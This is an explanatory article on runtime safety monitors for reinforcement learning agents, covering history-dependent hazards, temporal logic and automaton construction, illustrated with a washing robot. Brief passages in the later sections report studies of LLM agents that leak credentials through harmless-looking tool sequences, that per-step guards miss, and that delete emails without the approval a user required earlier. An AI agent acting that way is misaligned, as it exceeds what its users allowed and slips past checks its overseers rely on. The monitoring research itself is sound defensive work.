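# Runtime safety monitors for reinforcement learning agents: detecting hazards spread across many states

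## Agents, traces and runtime monitors

A runtime safety monitor is a program that runs alongside an autonomous agent, reads a record of the agent's behaviour as it unfolds, and reports at each step whether the agent has broken a stated rule. The technique comes from software engineering, where it is called runtime verification. Researchers have since applied it to reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Some safety rules concern a single moment, such as "do not touch the wall". Others concern the order of events, how long a condition lasts, or how much of something builds up, and to check these a monitor must keep some memory of earlier steps.

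### The agent and its environment

RL researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the world can be in, and a set of actions open to the agent. For every state s and action a, it gives transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a method for training agents under safety rules, adds a set of initial states and treats the transition probabilities as generally unknown, as they usually are to a learning agent.

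The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, if a robot in a corridor tries a door, its chance of getting through is the same whether it arrived a moment ago or an hour ago. This is an assumption about the model, so a designer who finds that some piece of history does affect what happens next, such as how far the battery has drained, must add it to the state.

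A policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses its next action. Formally it gives a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state, so the same state can lead to different actions on different occasions. In deep RL the policy is a neural network that takes in the state, or sensor readings that stand in for it, and puts out an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the sum

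R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. As Goodall and Belardinelli note, some policy that looks only at the current state always does as well on this sum as any other. An engineer who cares about nothing but the reward can therefore leave memory out of the policy altogether.

An episode is one run from an initial state to an end state. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), which presents a monitoring method for deep RL agents, defines an episode as a finite sequence of state-action pairs that ends where the agent can take no further action. It treats an episode as unsafe if it contains an unsafe state, such as a collision. This definition works well for collisions but less well for hazards that depend on the order of events or build up over time, where there may be no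 single unsafe state.

### Labels, traces and the washing rule

A robot's full state may contain thousands of numbers, while a safety rule usually involves two or three facts. A labelling function extracts such facts by mapping each state to the set of labels that are true in it. A label is a true-or-false statement such as "in the laboratory", called an atomic proposition in the formal literature. The trace of a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … is the sequence of label sets that the function assigns to its states.

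Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, illustrate the idea with a robot in an office building. Each room has a label, and another label records whether the conference room is busy. One rule forbids the robot from being in the conference room when the room is busy. Both facts appear in the same label set, so checking the current state is enough to detect a violation.

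The next example is a smaller building, where looking at a single state is not enough to detect the hazard. A robot works in four rooms: a waste bay (W), a corridor (C), a room with a sink (S) and a laboratory (L). Every trip between the other three rooms goes through the corridor. A door occasionally sticks, so an attempt to go from the corridor to the laboratory might succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the robot in the corridor. The robot has jobs in the waste bay and the laboratory and earns a reward of 1 each time it arrives at either. A trip to the sink takes two steps and earns nothing, so the reward gives the robot no reason to wash.

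Three labels are enough. The label *waste* is true in W, *wash* is true in S (arriving at the sink counts as washing) and *lab* is true in L. None of them is true in the corridor, so its label set is empty (∅). The rule is that a robot that has visited the waste bay must wash before it enters the laboratory. In terms of the labels, once *waste* has been true, *lab* must stay false until a step at which *wash* is true. A robot that has never visited the waste bay may enter the laboratory without washing, and a robot that washes and then goes back to the waste bay has to wash again before entering.

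Here is one run, as states and as labels:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | C | W | C | S | C | L | C | W | C | L |
| Labels | ∅ | {waste} | ∅ | {wash} | ∅ | {lab} | ∅ | {waste} | ∅ | {lab} |

The robot enters the laboratory at steps 5 and 9. The first entry is allowed because the robot washed at step 3. The second entry breaks the rule, and washing afterwards can't undo the violation.

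The choice of labels limits what a monitor can check. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, therefore treats this choice as part of writing the specification. Suppose the building has no sensor at the sink. A robot that goes from the waste bay to the sink and then to the laboratory produces the observed trace {waste}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {lab}. A robot that leaves the waste bay, spends three steps in the corridor and then enters the laboratory produces the same trace, so no monitor can tell from it whether the robot visited the sink.

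### What a runtime monitor does

Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". Under their definition, the verdict can be true, false, or a probability that the run satisfies the rule. A monitor can work offline, on recorded runs, or online, while the agent is acting. Preventing harm calls for online monitoring. In practice, an online monitor has to update its verdict as each new label set arrives, without storing the whole trace and searching back through it.

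The washing rule needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the robot has been in the waste bay since it last washed. In the run above, the bit switches on at step 1, off at step 3 and on again at step 7. At step 9, *lab* is true while the bit is on, so the monitor's verdict becomes false. The standard way to build this kind of memory for rules in general is an automaton, a machine with finitely many memory states.

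Before step 9, the robot has not broken the rule, but it still might. To handle such cases, the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) use three verdicts: true when the observations guarantee that the rule holds, false when they guarantee that it does not, and inconclusive otherwise. For the washing rule, the monitor never returns "true" during a run, because the robot can always return to the waste bay and break the rule later. The verdict stays "inconclusive" for as long as the robot obeys the rule.

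Bartocci and colleagues warn that writers in the field use "monitoring" and "verification" inconsistently. Some take monitoring to imply interaction with the system and verification to mean passive observation, while others use the terms interchangeably.

### Tests, proofs and penalties

Engineers have other ways to make a policy safe, and each leaves something for a monitor to do.

Testing before deployment means running the agent in a chosen set of situations and checking its behaviour. A monitor can do the checking in such tests, and Leucker and Schallhart remark that building one into the finished system amounts to "testing forever". A built-in monitor checks the runs that occur after deployment, which can include failures that testing missed. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, for example, has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 independent test episodes.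 Zolfagharian and colleagues add that engineers often train agents in simulators and then deploy them where the dynamics can change over time, so a policy may stop being safe without anyone having altered it. Neural policies are also known to generalise poorly outside their training conditions, which Manganaris and colleagues count among the main obstacles to trusting them.

A policy's actions help determine which states it will face, unlike an image classifier's outputs, which don't affect the next image. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that small errors can therefore compound, and that a policy which withstands disturbances at every step may still violate a safety rule after many steps.

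A more ambitious alternative to monitoring is to prove that the system always obeys the rule. Model checking, the main automatic form of proof, takes a model of the system and checks whether every possible run obeys the rule. A monitor checks only the run in progress, which is far easier and needs no model of the system. However, a monitor's clean record does not prove that future runs will obey the rule. If a full proof were available for every learned policy, the case for monitoring would be much weaker.

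Such proofs are hard to get for neural policies. The simplest version of the problem ignores time. For example, an obstacle stands directly ahead of a robot with slightly noisy sensors, and the verifier has to check whether any reading within the noise range would make the policy choose "forward". Marzari and colleagues report that even this one-step problem is NP-hard for the standard kinds of network, which in practice means that the worst-case time to compute an exact answer grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore compute conservative bounds on the output, which are quicker to obtain but sometimes too loose to settle the question. The bounds get looser over many steps. A rule about the order of events makes the problem larger still, because the verifier has to track the rule's memory together with the environment's state. Policies with their own internal memory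 are even harder to verify, and Marzari and colleagues list them among the open problems.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a verifier that treats a neural controller and the physics of the system it controls as one problem. The paper compares CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition, in which a controlled system must reach a goal region and stay out of unsafe ones. The problems are small, with at most 12 state variables and 50 time steps. CLIPPER did best, handling 10 of the 12 and certifying six of the eight whose specifications actually hold. None of the tools could settle the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem. Still, progress is quick. On a unicycle model, CLIPPER needed 79 seconds, while an older tool took over four and a half hours. But Akinwande et al. call scalability "the central obstacle",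 and a household robot with camera input would involve far more than 12 variables.

A proof is about a model, and the real machine may behave differently. Leucker and Schallhart recommend monitoring properties that engineers have already proved, as a double check, and also monitoring the proof's assumptions about the environment. Bollig stresses that engineers also use analysis in advance to build monitors and establish that they are correct.

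The remaining alternative is to penalise harm during training. The most common scheme gives unsafe events a cost and trains the policy to maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost within a threshold. It scales to complex environments and reduces violations, but Goodall and Belardinelli object that it enforces safety only in expectation. Suppose the threshold for the washing robot is 0.01 breaches per episode. A policy that contaminates the laboratory in one episode out of a hundred satisfies the constraint, yet over 10,000 episodes it will do so about 100 times. Discounting can weaken the constraint further: with γ = 0.99, a breach at step 200 counts for only about 13 per cent of a breach at the start. The penalty also acts only during training, so nothing in this scheme stops the trained robot if it heads for the laboratory unwashed.

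### Reporting, blocking and training

What happens after the verdict depends on the role that engineers give the monitor, and there are three.

Some monitors only report violations and leave the program alone. This is the classical arrangement, and Leucker and Schallhart limit runtime verification proper to it. SMARLA, the method of Zolfagharian and colleagues, works this way for RL agents, except that it estimates the probability of a violation before one occurs. It reads the agent's Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring. When the probability of a violation is high enough, SMARLA triggers a safety mechanism that has to be chosen and built separately. That mechanism might hand control to a human driver or apply the emergency brakes.

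A monitor may block an action. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) explain that detection alone is often not enough for physical systems, because by the time a monitor detects a coming violation, there may be no sequence of inputs that can prevent it. They therefore pair the monitor with a backup controller and check each proposed input before the system executes it. In RL, a component that uses a monitor to override unsafe actions is called a shield. Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG is a recent example.

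A monitor may also supply a training signal. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) build monitors that read a trace and output a reward at every step. When the agent violates a safety rule, the monitor switches to a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the trace. The agent therefore cannot make up for a violation, such as driving through a red light, by behaving well later. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) also derives rewards from a language designed for monitoring.

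For the washing robot, all three roles can use the same one-bit memory. The simplest reporting monitor raises its alarm at step 9, when the unwashed robot is already in the laboratory. A blocking monitor has to act at step 8, while the robot is still in the corridor, by refusing the move to the laboratory and sending the robot to the sink. A training monitor can wait until step 9 to apply its penalty, in the hope that the policy learns to wash over many episodes. Used alone, a training monitor has the same weakness as other penalties: the finished policy may wash nearly always, but nothing intervenes when it does not. A blocking monitor does intervene, but its false alarms are more disruptive because they keep a clean robot out of the laboratory, while those from a reporting monitor waste an operator's time.

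## Hazards that no single state reveals

Computer scientists call a rule about a single moment, such as "do not touch the wall", an invariant. In *Safety and Liveness Properties*, Katoen (2007) defines a trace A₀A₁A₂… as satisfying an invariant with condition Φ exactly when every label set Aⱼ satisfies Φ. A single-state monitor, whose verdict depends only on the current state or on the current state and action, can check an invariant perfectly by evaluating Φ at each step and raising an alarm the first time Φ is false.

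Invariants are one kind of safety property, a rule whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. The trace up to that point is called a bad prefix, because nothing that happens later can repair it. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give the example of German traffic lights, where a yellow phase must precede every red phase. This rule is a safety property but not an invariant, because a red light breaks it only if the light before it was not yellow.

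### Two runs that end in the same state

A hazard is history-dependent if two possible runs end in the same state, neither breaks the rule before its last step, and the last step breaks the rule in only one of them.

Without the condition on earlier steps, even "do not touch the wall" would count as history-dependent, because two robots can both be in the corridor when only one of them has previously hit the wall. But a single-state monitor can detect that violation, because it raises its alarm when the robot touches the wall.

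With this condition, the definition divides all safety properties into invariants over the environment's states and rules with at least one pair of runs that a single-state monitor cannot tell apart. Suppose that a rule has no such pair. Then, while the rule is unbroken, whether the next step breaks it depends only on the state that the step leads to. If B is the set of all states that would break it, the rule is equivalent to "never be in B", which is an invariant.

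The washing rule has such a pair. One robot goes from the waste bay through the corridor to the laboratory (W C L), and another from the sink through the corridor to the laboratory (S C L). The first breaks the rule on arrival and the second doesn't. A single-state monitor receives L in both cases, so it must give both robots the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. Showing the monitor the action as well does not help, since both robots chose "go to the laboratory" in the corridor.

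To see what this costs, take 100 visits to the laboratory, of which five are by an unwashed robot. A single-state monitor can do little more than choose which errors to make:

| Monitor | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| Always alarms in L | 95 | 0 |
| Never alarms in L | 0 | 5 |
| Alarms in L at random, one time in ten | 9.5 on average | 4.5 on average |
| Remembers one bit | 0 | 0 |

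The monitor that never alarms is correct on 95 per cent of visits but misses every violation. Always alarming is better only if a missed violation is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a blocking monitor that did this would shut the robot out of the laboratory altogether. More data wouldn't help. A neural network trained on a million visits, with only the current room as input, would at best learn to output a risk of 0.05 for every visit. That estimate is correct on average but can't distinguish the visits with violations from the rest.

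### Why a longer window does not fix it

Letting the monitor look at the last few states instead of one is not enough, however many states the window holds. A window of three states can tell W C L from S C L. But the laboratory door sometimes sticks, and then the robot spends another step in the corridor. The runs W C C L and S C C L have the same last three states, C C L. In general, if the robot spends k − 1 steps in the corridor before it enters the laboratory, a window of k states contains k − 1 copies of C followed by L, whether the run began in W or S.

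A long window can miss the hazard but may still work well in practice. If the robot tries the door at every step and each attempt fails with probability 0.1, a window of five states misses the previous room only when three attempts in a row fail, or about once in 1,000 entries. This rate holds only if the robot never waits. If the robot parks in the corridor to recharge, or its policy has learned to pause there, a window of five states misses the previous room every time.

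The washing rule's one-bit memory does not have this weakness, because the bit keeps its value however long the robot stays in the corridor. An automaton, the subject of the next section, represents this bit with two of its memory states.

A monitor must also remember the right kind of information. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) ranks security monitors by the information they keep, from memoryless monitors at the bottom to monitors that keep the full history at the top. In between is a monitor that stores the set of past events without their order. This is enough for some real rules, such as the "Chinese Wall" policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's, regardless of the order in which the consultant opened the earlier files. But it is not enough for the washing rule, because the robot may enter the laboratory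 after W C S C but not after S C W C, and both histories contain the same set of rooms.

Fong then allows the monitor to delete events from its set, and shows that this lets it enforce more rules, though still not all of them. Deletion is enough for the washing robot. If the monitor deletes "waste bay" whenever the robot washes, whether the set contains "waste bay" gives the same information as the one bit.

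### Five kinds of history-dependent hazard

Order is only one way in which the past can matter. The table gives a rule of each kind for the same building.

| Kind | Rule for the robot | What the monitor must remember | Is a fixed window enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Wash between the waste bay and the laboratory | One bit | No |
| Deadline | Wash within 10 steps of visiting the waste bay | Steps since the earliest visit not yet followed by a wash | Yes, 11 states |
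| Duration | Spend at most 5 steps in a row in the corridor, which is a fire exit | Length of the current stay | Yes, 6 states |
| Repetition | After leaving the waste bay, do not return within 20 steps of the last visit | Steps since the last visit | Yes, 21 states |
| Accumulated amount | Absorb at most 50 units of radiation per episode, at one unit per trip to the waste bay | Running total | No |

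A window works for a deadline, a duration or a repetition because the rule sets how far back the monitor has to look. But a window wastes memory. If the corridor limit were 1,000 steps, the window would have to hold 1,001 states, whereas a counter would need about ten bits.

Order hazards are common in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, and he enforces it with a single two-valued variable. The same pattern occurs in agents built on large language models (LLMs), which call tools such as a file reader or an email client. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a study of how such agents come to break safety rules, points out that reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe, but reading a document that contains credentials and then sending an email is a data leak.

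*SafetyDrift* concludes that monitors that evaluate each step cannot detect such hazards. This is true if the monitor receives only the action and its immediate context, but a monitor that evaluates each step with the whole transcript has the information it needs to stop the email. According to *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring LLM agents, existing guards typically process each decision independently, which makes it hard for them to detect risk that builds up from harmless-looking actions.

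Some rules need a time limit before a monitor can detect violations. Schneider considers the requirement that a system must not deny a user a resource forever. No finite wait violates this requirement, because the system could still grant the resource later, so it is not a safety property and a monitor can never report a violation. If the designer sets a maximum waiting time, or deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property, and the monitor needs only a timer. A duration rule also needs a timer, but it limits how long a condition can last, while a deadline limits the wait for an event.

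*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield for a robot that has to reach a target without a map. The shield enforces two kinds of rule. One concerns collisions, which the shield can check for using the current observation and the proposed action. The other limits repetition by forbidding the robot from returning to a region within a set number of steps, so that it doesn't drive in circles. Being in the region is harmless, and this rule is there mainly to help the robot reach its target.

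Tracking accumulated amounts takes the most memory. In another of the RWTH Aachen examples, a drinks machine must never have released more drinks than customers have inserted coins. The monitor has to track the difference between the two totals, which has no upper limit if customers can keep inserting coins. A fixed budget is easier to track. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) handles a cumulative cost limit by tracking the remaining budget, separately from hard rules that exclude certain actions in the current state. If each trip to the waste bay uses one unit of a 50-unit radiation budget, the 51st trip looks exactly like the first, so the monitor needs the remaining budget to tell them apart.

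### Two look-alikes

Some hazards also seem to escape a single-state monitor, but for reasons that have nothing to do with order, duration or accumulation.

Suppose that a robot is driving towards a wall 1.5 metres away at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall. A monitor that checks only for contact raises its alarm too late. Remembering earlier states would not help, because the robot will hit the wall from that distance and speed however it got there. The monitor needs to predict what will happen from the current state. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates the safe set, which contains the states that satisfy every constraint now, from the feasible set, which contains the states from which the policy will go on satisfying them. The braking robot is in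 the safe set but outside the feasible set. Shields address the problem of computing which states make a violation unavoidable.

A rule can require both memory and look-ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that even after a designer adds the monitor's memory to the state, a state not labelled "unsafe" may still carry a high and unavoidable probability of a later violation. For the washing robot, the bit records that the robot is dirty. If a fault then locked the sink and forced the robot towards the laboratory, the monitor would need a model of the building to predict the violation.

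Poor sensors can also hide a hazard, but this is a different problem from history dependence. The robot that Kim and colleagues study senses obstacles only through a lidar, which measures distances in a finite set of directions. A thin post between two beams is a hazard in the present state, but it doesn't appear in the robot's observation. Remembering earlier scans might help, since a beam may have hit the post a moment ago, but a better lidar would also help. In the history-dependent case, the two runs end in the same state, so even a perfect sensor for that state would not distinguish them. Methods for estimating hidden states are covered under risk estimation.

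This test depends on what counts as the state. If the danger in the laboratory comes from dirt on the robot's wheels, a sensor that detected the dirt would reveal the hazard without any memory of earlier states. Low and Kumar (2024) make the general point in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* that safety constraints often depend on history because the state description leaves out something relevant. Other rules depend on events that leave no physical trace. If two managers must approve a payment before an agent sends it, nothing about the money shows whether they did, so someone must have kept a record of the approvals.

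### What if the state recorded more?

If a designer can turn any history-dependent hazard into a single-state one by adding information to the state, one could object that the distinction only reflects how the designer described the world.

A designer can add information about the past to the state. If the state includes the entire history, a monitor can answer every question about the past from the current state alone. *Invariants*, Løvengreen's lecture slides on concurrent programs, notes that safety properties become invariants once history variables are available. Fong similarly observes that if every event includes the time it happened, his weaker, set-based monitor can work out the order of events from the set and enforce everything that a monitor with the full history can.

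The washing robot's monitor needs only one bit of memory. Six combinations of room and bit can occur: the waste bay with the bit on, the sink with it off, and the corridor and the laboratory each with it on or off. Such a pair of environment state and monitor memory is called a product state. The washing rule becomes "never be in the laboratory with the bit on", which is an invariant, so a single-state monitor that receives product states can check it perfectly.

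So whether a hazard is history-dependent depends on how the designer describes the state. Enlarging the state to include the relevant history still requires memory, and the designer has to decide what to store, how much of it, and what will set and update it at the right moments.

A memory that stores the whole history always works in principle, but over 100 steps the robot can choose among three rooms 50 times, which gives at least 3⁵⁰ histories, or about 7 × 10²³. No history recurs within a run, so a learning agent would never revisit a state and could learn little from repetition. A useful memory merges histories whose differences don't matter to the rule. It must also contain enough information to be updated when the next event arrives. In Fong's formulation, two histories with the same summary must still have the same summary after the same next event. The washing bit meets this condition,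 but a record of only which room the robot was in two steps ago does not, because updating it requires knowing where the robot was one step ago.

The amount of memory matters because each separate memory can multiply the number of states. Ten independent rules with one bit each would turn the building's four rooms into as many as 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 product states. Unlimited memory can make a question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to answer it in every case. Kim and colleagues want to prove in advance that their shield will always have a safe action to offer, which is undecidable if the rules can refer back through earlier values without limit. They make the problem decidable by using a finite number of regions and steps, and by assuming that the shield can predict the relevant part of the robot's next state.

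*Agentproof*, a tool that checks the workflows of LLM agents before they run, expresses each safety rule as a small automaton with as few as two states. *Agentproof* (2026) reports that all 15 of the practical agent policies in its evaluation fit this format. This suggests that useful monitors can be small, but 15 policies are a small sample, and a format built for simple rules is most likely to be used for simple rules.

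A designer can build the memory into the environment's state, but then each new rule changes the state that the policy was trained on. Low and Kumar put a summary of the history in a separate safety model, so that engineers can add newly discovered unsafe patterns without always having to change the underlying state space. But a separate model causes a problem if the policy can't read the summary. In the corridor, a policy that is told only which room the robot is in must choose its next move with the same probabilities whether the robot is clean or dirty. If it sometimes goes to the waste bay and sometimes to the laboratory, it will eventually go straight from the waste bay to the laboratory. To stay safe, it must give up one of its two jobs or rely on a shield to stop it. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore train their policies on product states, which they describe as the minimum information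 needed to learn optimal safe behaviour.

A third option is to rely on the agent to remember what has happened. LLM agents seem well suited to this, since their input can include everything that has happened so far. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and says that it must get approval before deleting any email. After a long unrelated conversation, the user asks it to resume the task but does not repeat the rule. Across 103 scenarios, each run five times, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke the earlier rule in 11.5 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 6.4 to 17.1) even though it completed the matching task safely when the user restated the rule.

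Nobody had attacked the agent or withdrawn the rule. Shen and colleagues then added a component that stores such rules outside the agent and reminds it of them. They also added an audit layer that keeps its own record of approvals and other past events and checks each action before it takes effect. With both in place, they observed no such failures on GPT-5.5, but we cannot tell from this result how much the audit layer's record contributed by itself.

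## Turning a temporal rule into an automaton

For the washing rule, an engineer can see at once what the monitor has to remember. This is easy to get wrong for a more complicated rule, so engineers usually write the rule in a formal language and have a program derive the monitor from it. The most common language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed for computer programs in 1977. The monitor is usually a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), in which the current memory state and the next label set determine the next memory state.

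### The operators of temporal logic

An LTL formula combines labels using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→), and operators that refer to later steps. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any two formulas.

| Operator | Name | True at step i when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xφ | next | φ is true at step i + 1 | X wash: the robot is at the sink one step from now |
| Gφ | always | φ is true at step i and at every later step | G ¬lab: the robot stays out of the laboratory for good |
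| Fφ | eventually | φ is true at step i or at some later step | F wash: the robot washes sooner or later |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step k ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i to k − 1 | ¬lab U wash: the robot stays out until it washes, and it does wash |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true for ever | ¬lab W wash: the robot stays out until it washes, but it may never wash |

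X and U are the only basic temporal operators. Fφ is short for "true U φ", Gφ for ¬F¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ Gφ.

In this notation, the washing rule is

G(waste → (¬lab W wash))

Whenever the robot is in the waste bay, it must stay out of the laboratory from that step until it washes. The rule uses W rather than U because U would also require the robot to wash eventually. Under U, a robot that visited the waste bay and then stayed in the corridor forever would break the rule, even though it never endangered the laboratory.

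LTL describes infinite runs, but a robot's episodes end. The finite-trace version, LTLf, uses the same operators on runs that have a last step. Gφ then requires φ at every step through the last, and Fφ requires φ at some step no later than the last. Xφ is always false at the last step because there is no next step. An episode that ends while the robot is still dirty satisfies the washing rule but would violate the version with U.

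*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses LTLf to check robot arms doing household tasks. It allows only invariants, written with G, and ordering rules, written with W. Every violation of such a rule has a bad prefix, so the monitor can report it at the step where it happens.

### Deriving the washing automaton

The derivation starts by listing the label sets the monitor may have to read. Three labels give 2³ = 8 sets. The robot can only be in one room at a time, so only four occur: ∅, {waste}, {wash} and {lab}. The formula also covers the other four, which a faulty sensor might produce. For example, under the formula, a robot that is at the sink and in the laboratory at the same step counts as having washed in time.

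Next come the bad prefixes. A finite trace breaks the washing rule exactly when *waste* is true at some step i, *lab* is true at some later step j, and *wash* is false at every step in between. As a pattern, a bad prefix is any trace of the form

anything, {waste}, any number of ∅ or {waste}, {lab}, anything

A small automaton can recognise this pattern if it is allowed to guess. It starts in state 0 and can stay there whatever it reads. When it reads {waste}, it can instead move to state 1, guessing that this visit will cause the violation. In state 1, it stays there on ∅ or {waste} and moves to state 2 on {lab}. It has no move on {wash}, so the guess fails. State 2 means the rule is broken, and the automaton never leaves it. A trace is a bad prefix if at least one series of guesses ends in state 2.

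A monitor cannot guess, but it can keep track of every state that the guessing automaton might be in. Computer scientists call this the power-set construction. Three states have eight subsets, of which only four can occur here:

| Possible states | ∅ | {waste} | {wash} | {lab} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | {0} | {0, 1} | {0} | {0} |
| {0, 1} | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | {0} | {0, 2} |
| {0, 2} | {0, 2} | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 2} | {0, 2} |
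| {0, 1, 2} | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 2} | {0, 2} |

This automaton is deterministic but larger than it needs to be. Once state 2 is among the possible states, it stays there, so the last two rows both mean "the rule is broken" and no later label can tell them apart. Minimisation merges such rows. It cannot merge {0} with {0, 1}, because reading {lab} breaks the rule from one and not from the other. Three memory states remain:

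| Memory state | ∅ | {waste} | {wash} | {lab} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | contaminated | clean | clean |
| contaminated | contaminated | contaminated | clean | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The states "clean" and "contaminated" are the two values of the robot's one bit. The third state records that a violation has happened.

Another way to find the states is formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into whatever the rest of the run must satisfy. Let R be the washing rule. After {waste}, the rest of the run must satisfy both R and ¬lab W wash. Reading ∅ leaves this requirement unchanged, {wash} reduces it to R, and {lab} turns it into "false". These three requirements match the three memory states. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) gives a computer-checked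 proof that formula progression is sound and complete up to finite traces.

Not every safety property has a finite automaton. Goodall and Belardinelli call those that do "regular", which is the standard term. Every safety property that LTL can express is regular, but some regular safety properties cannot be expressed in LTL. Suppose the robot may enter the laboratory only after an even number of visits to the waste bay. An automaton can track this with three memory states, "even", "odd" and one for the violation, but no LTL formula expresses the rule. The rule for the drinks machine is a safety property but not a regular one, because its monitor has to keep an unlimited count.

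### Running the monitor

Let L(s) be the label set of state s, and let δ be the transition table, so that δ(q, A) is the entry for memory state q and label set A. At each step the monitor computes

q(t+1) = δ(q(t), L(s(t+1)))

and raises an alarm if the result is "violated". The first label set needs care. Peng and colleagues set q(0) = δ(q_init, L(s(0))), which means that the monitor reads the first state before the agent does anything. For the washing robot, q_init is "clean". If the monitor skipped the first state, a robot that started in the waste bay would count as clean and could go straight to the laboratory.

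Here are two runs that start there:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe run | W | C | S | C | L | C |
| Memory state | contaminated | contaminated | clean | clean | clean | clean |
| Unsafe run | W | C | C | L | C | S |
| Memory state | contaminated | contaminated | contaminated | violated | violated | violated |

In the unsafe run, the door sticks at step 2, and the extra step in the corridor does not affect the memory. Washing at step 5 comes too late. Each update is a single table look-up, so updates do not slow down as the run gets longer.

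### A rule with a deadline

The second example concerns an underwater vehicle that collects divers. It must surface within 3 steps of picking up a diver. The labels are *pickup* and *surface*, which are never true together because the vehicle picks up divers under water. In LTL, the rule is

G(pickup → (X surface ∨ XX surface ∨ XXX surface))

The monitor has to know how many steps are left before the earliest deadline. An engineer can write down the automaton directly:

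| Memory state | surface | pickup | neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| no deadline | no deadline | 3 steps left | no deadline |
| 3 steps left | no deadline | 2 steps left | 2 steps left |
| 2 steps left | no deadline | 1 step left | 1 step left |
| 1 step left | no deadline | violated | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

A second pickup does not restart the countdown. If the vehicle collects divers at steps 1 and 3 and stays under water, the memory state is "3 steps left" at step 1, "2 steps left" at step 2, "1 step left" at step 3 and "violated" at step 4. A monitor that restarted the countdown at every pickup would not raise its alarm until step 6. If the vehicle kept collecting a diver every second step, that monitor would never raise an alarm, however long the first diver had been on board.

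### How the memory grows

A deadline of k steps requires k + 2 memory states, so the divers' 3-step deadline requires 5 and a 1,000-step deadline requires 1,002.

A deadline needs few monitor states because surfacing once is enough for everyone on board. Suppose instead that the vehicle must send a signal exactly k steps after each pickup. Each pickup now needs its own signal, so the monitor has to record which of the last k steps had a pickup. There are 2ᵏ possible patterns, and the smallest deterministic monitor has 2ᵏ + 1 states. For k = 10, this is 1,025 states, compared with 12 for the deadline.

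Combining rules into one automaton also multiplies the number of states. Ten independent rules like the washing rule need 2¹⁰ + 1 = 1,025 states in a single automaton, but only 30 in total across ten separate ones. The monitor only has to store the current state of each separate automaton. Together, these ten states carry the same information as the current state of the combined automaton, so the larger automaton doesn't have to be built.

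Separate automata are also easier to understand. Schneider recommends writing a security policy as a collection of simple automata and rejecting a run as soon as any of them rejects it. Peng and colleagues use one automaton per rule, so their monitor can report which rule a robot broke.

Separate automata can be slower to detect a conflict between rules. Suppose a second rule requires the underwater vehicle to stay down for at least 5 steps after each pickup. Once the vehicle picks up a diver, it is certain to break one of the two rules. A combined automaton would move to "violated" immediately, whereas separate ones would raise an alarm only when the vehicle broke a rule, up to three steps later. Engineers can find such conflicts before deployment by building the combined automaton, even if they deploy the separate ones.

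### True, false and inconclusive

A program that accepts any LTL formula must handle rules that are not safety properties. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) gives the standard treatment, which uses three verdicts. The verdict is false if no infinite continuation of the trace so far satisfies the rule (a bad prefix), true if every continuation does (a good prefix), and inconclusive otherwise.

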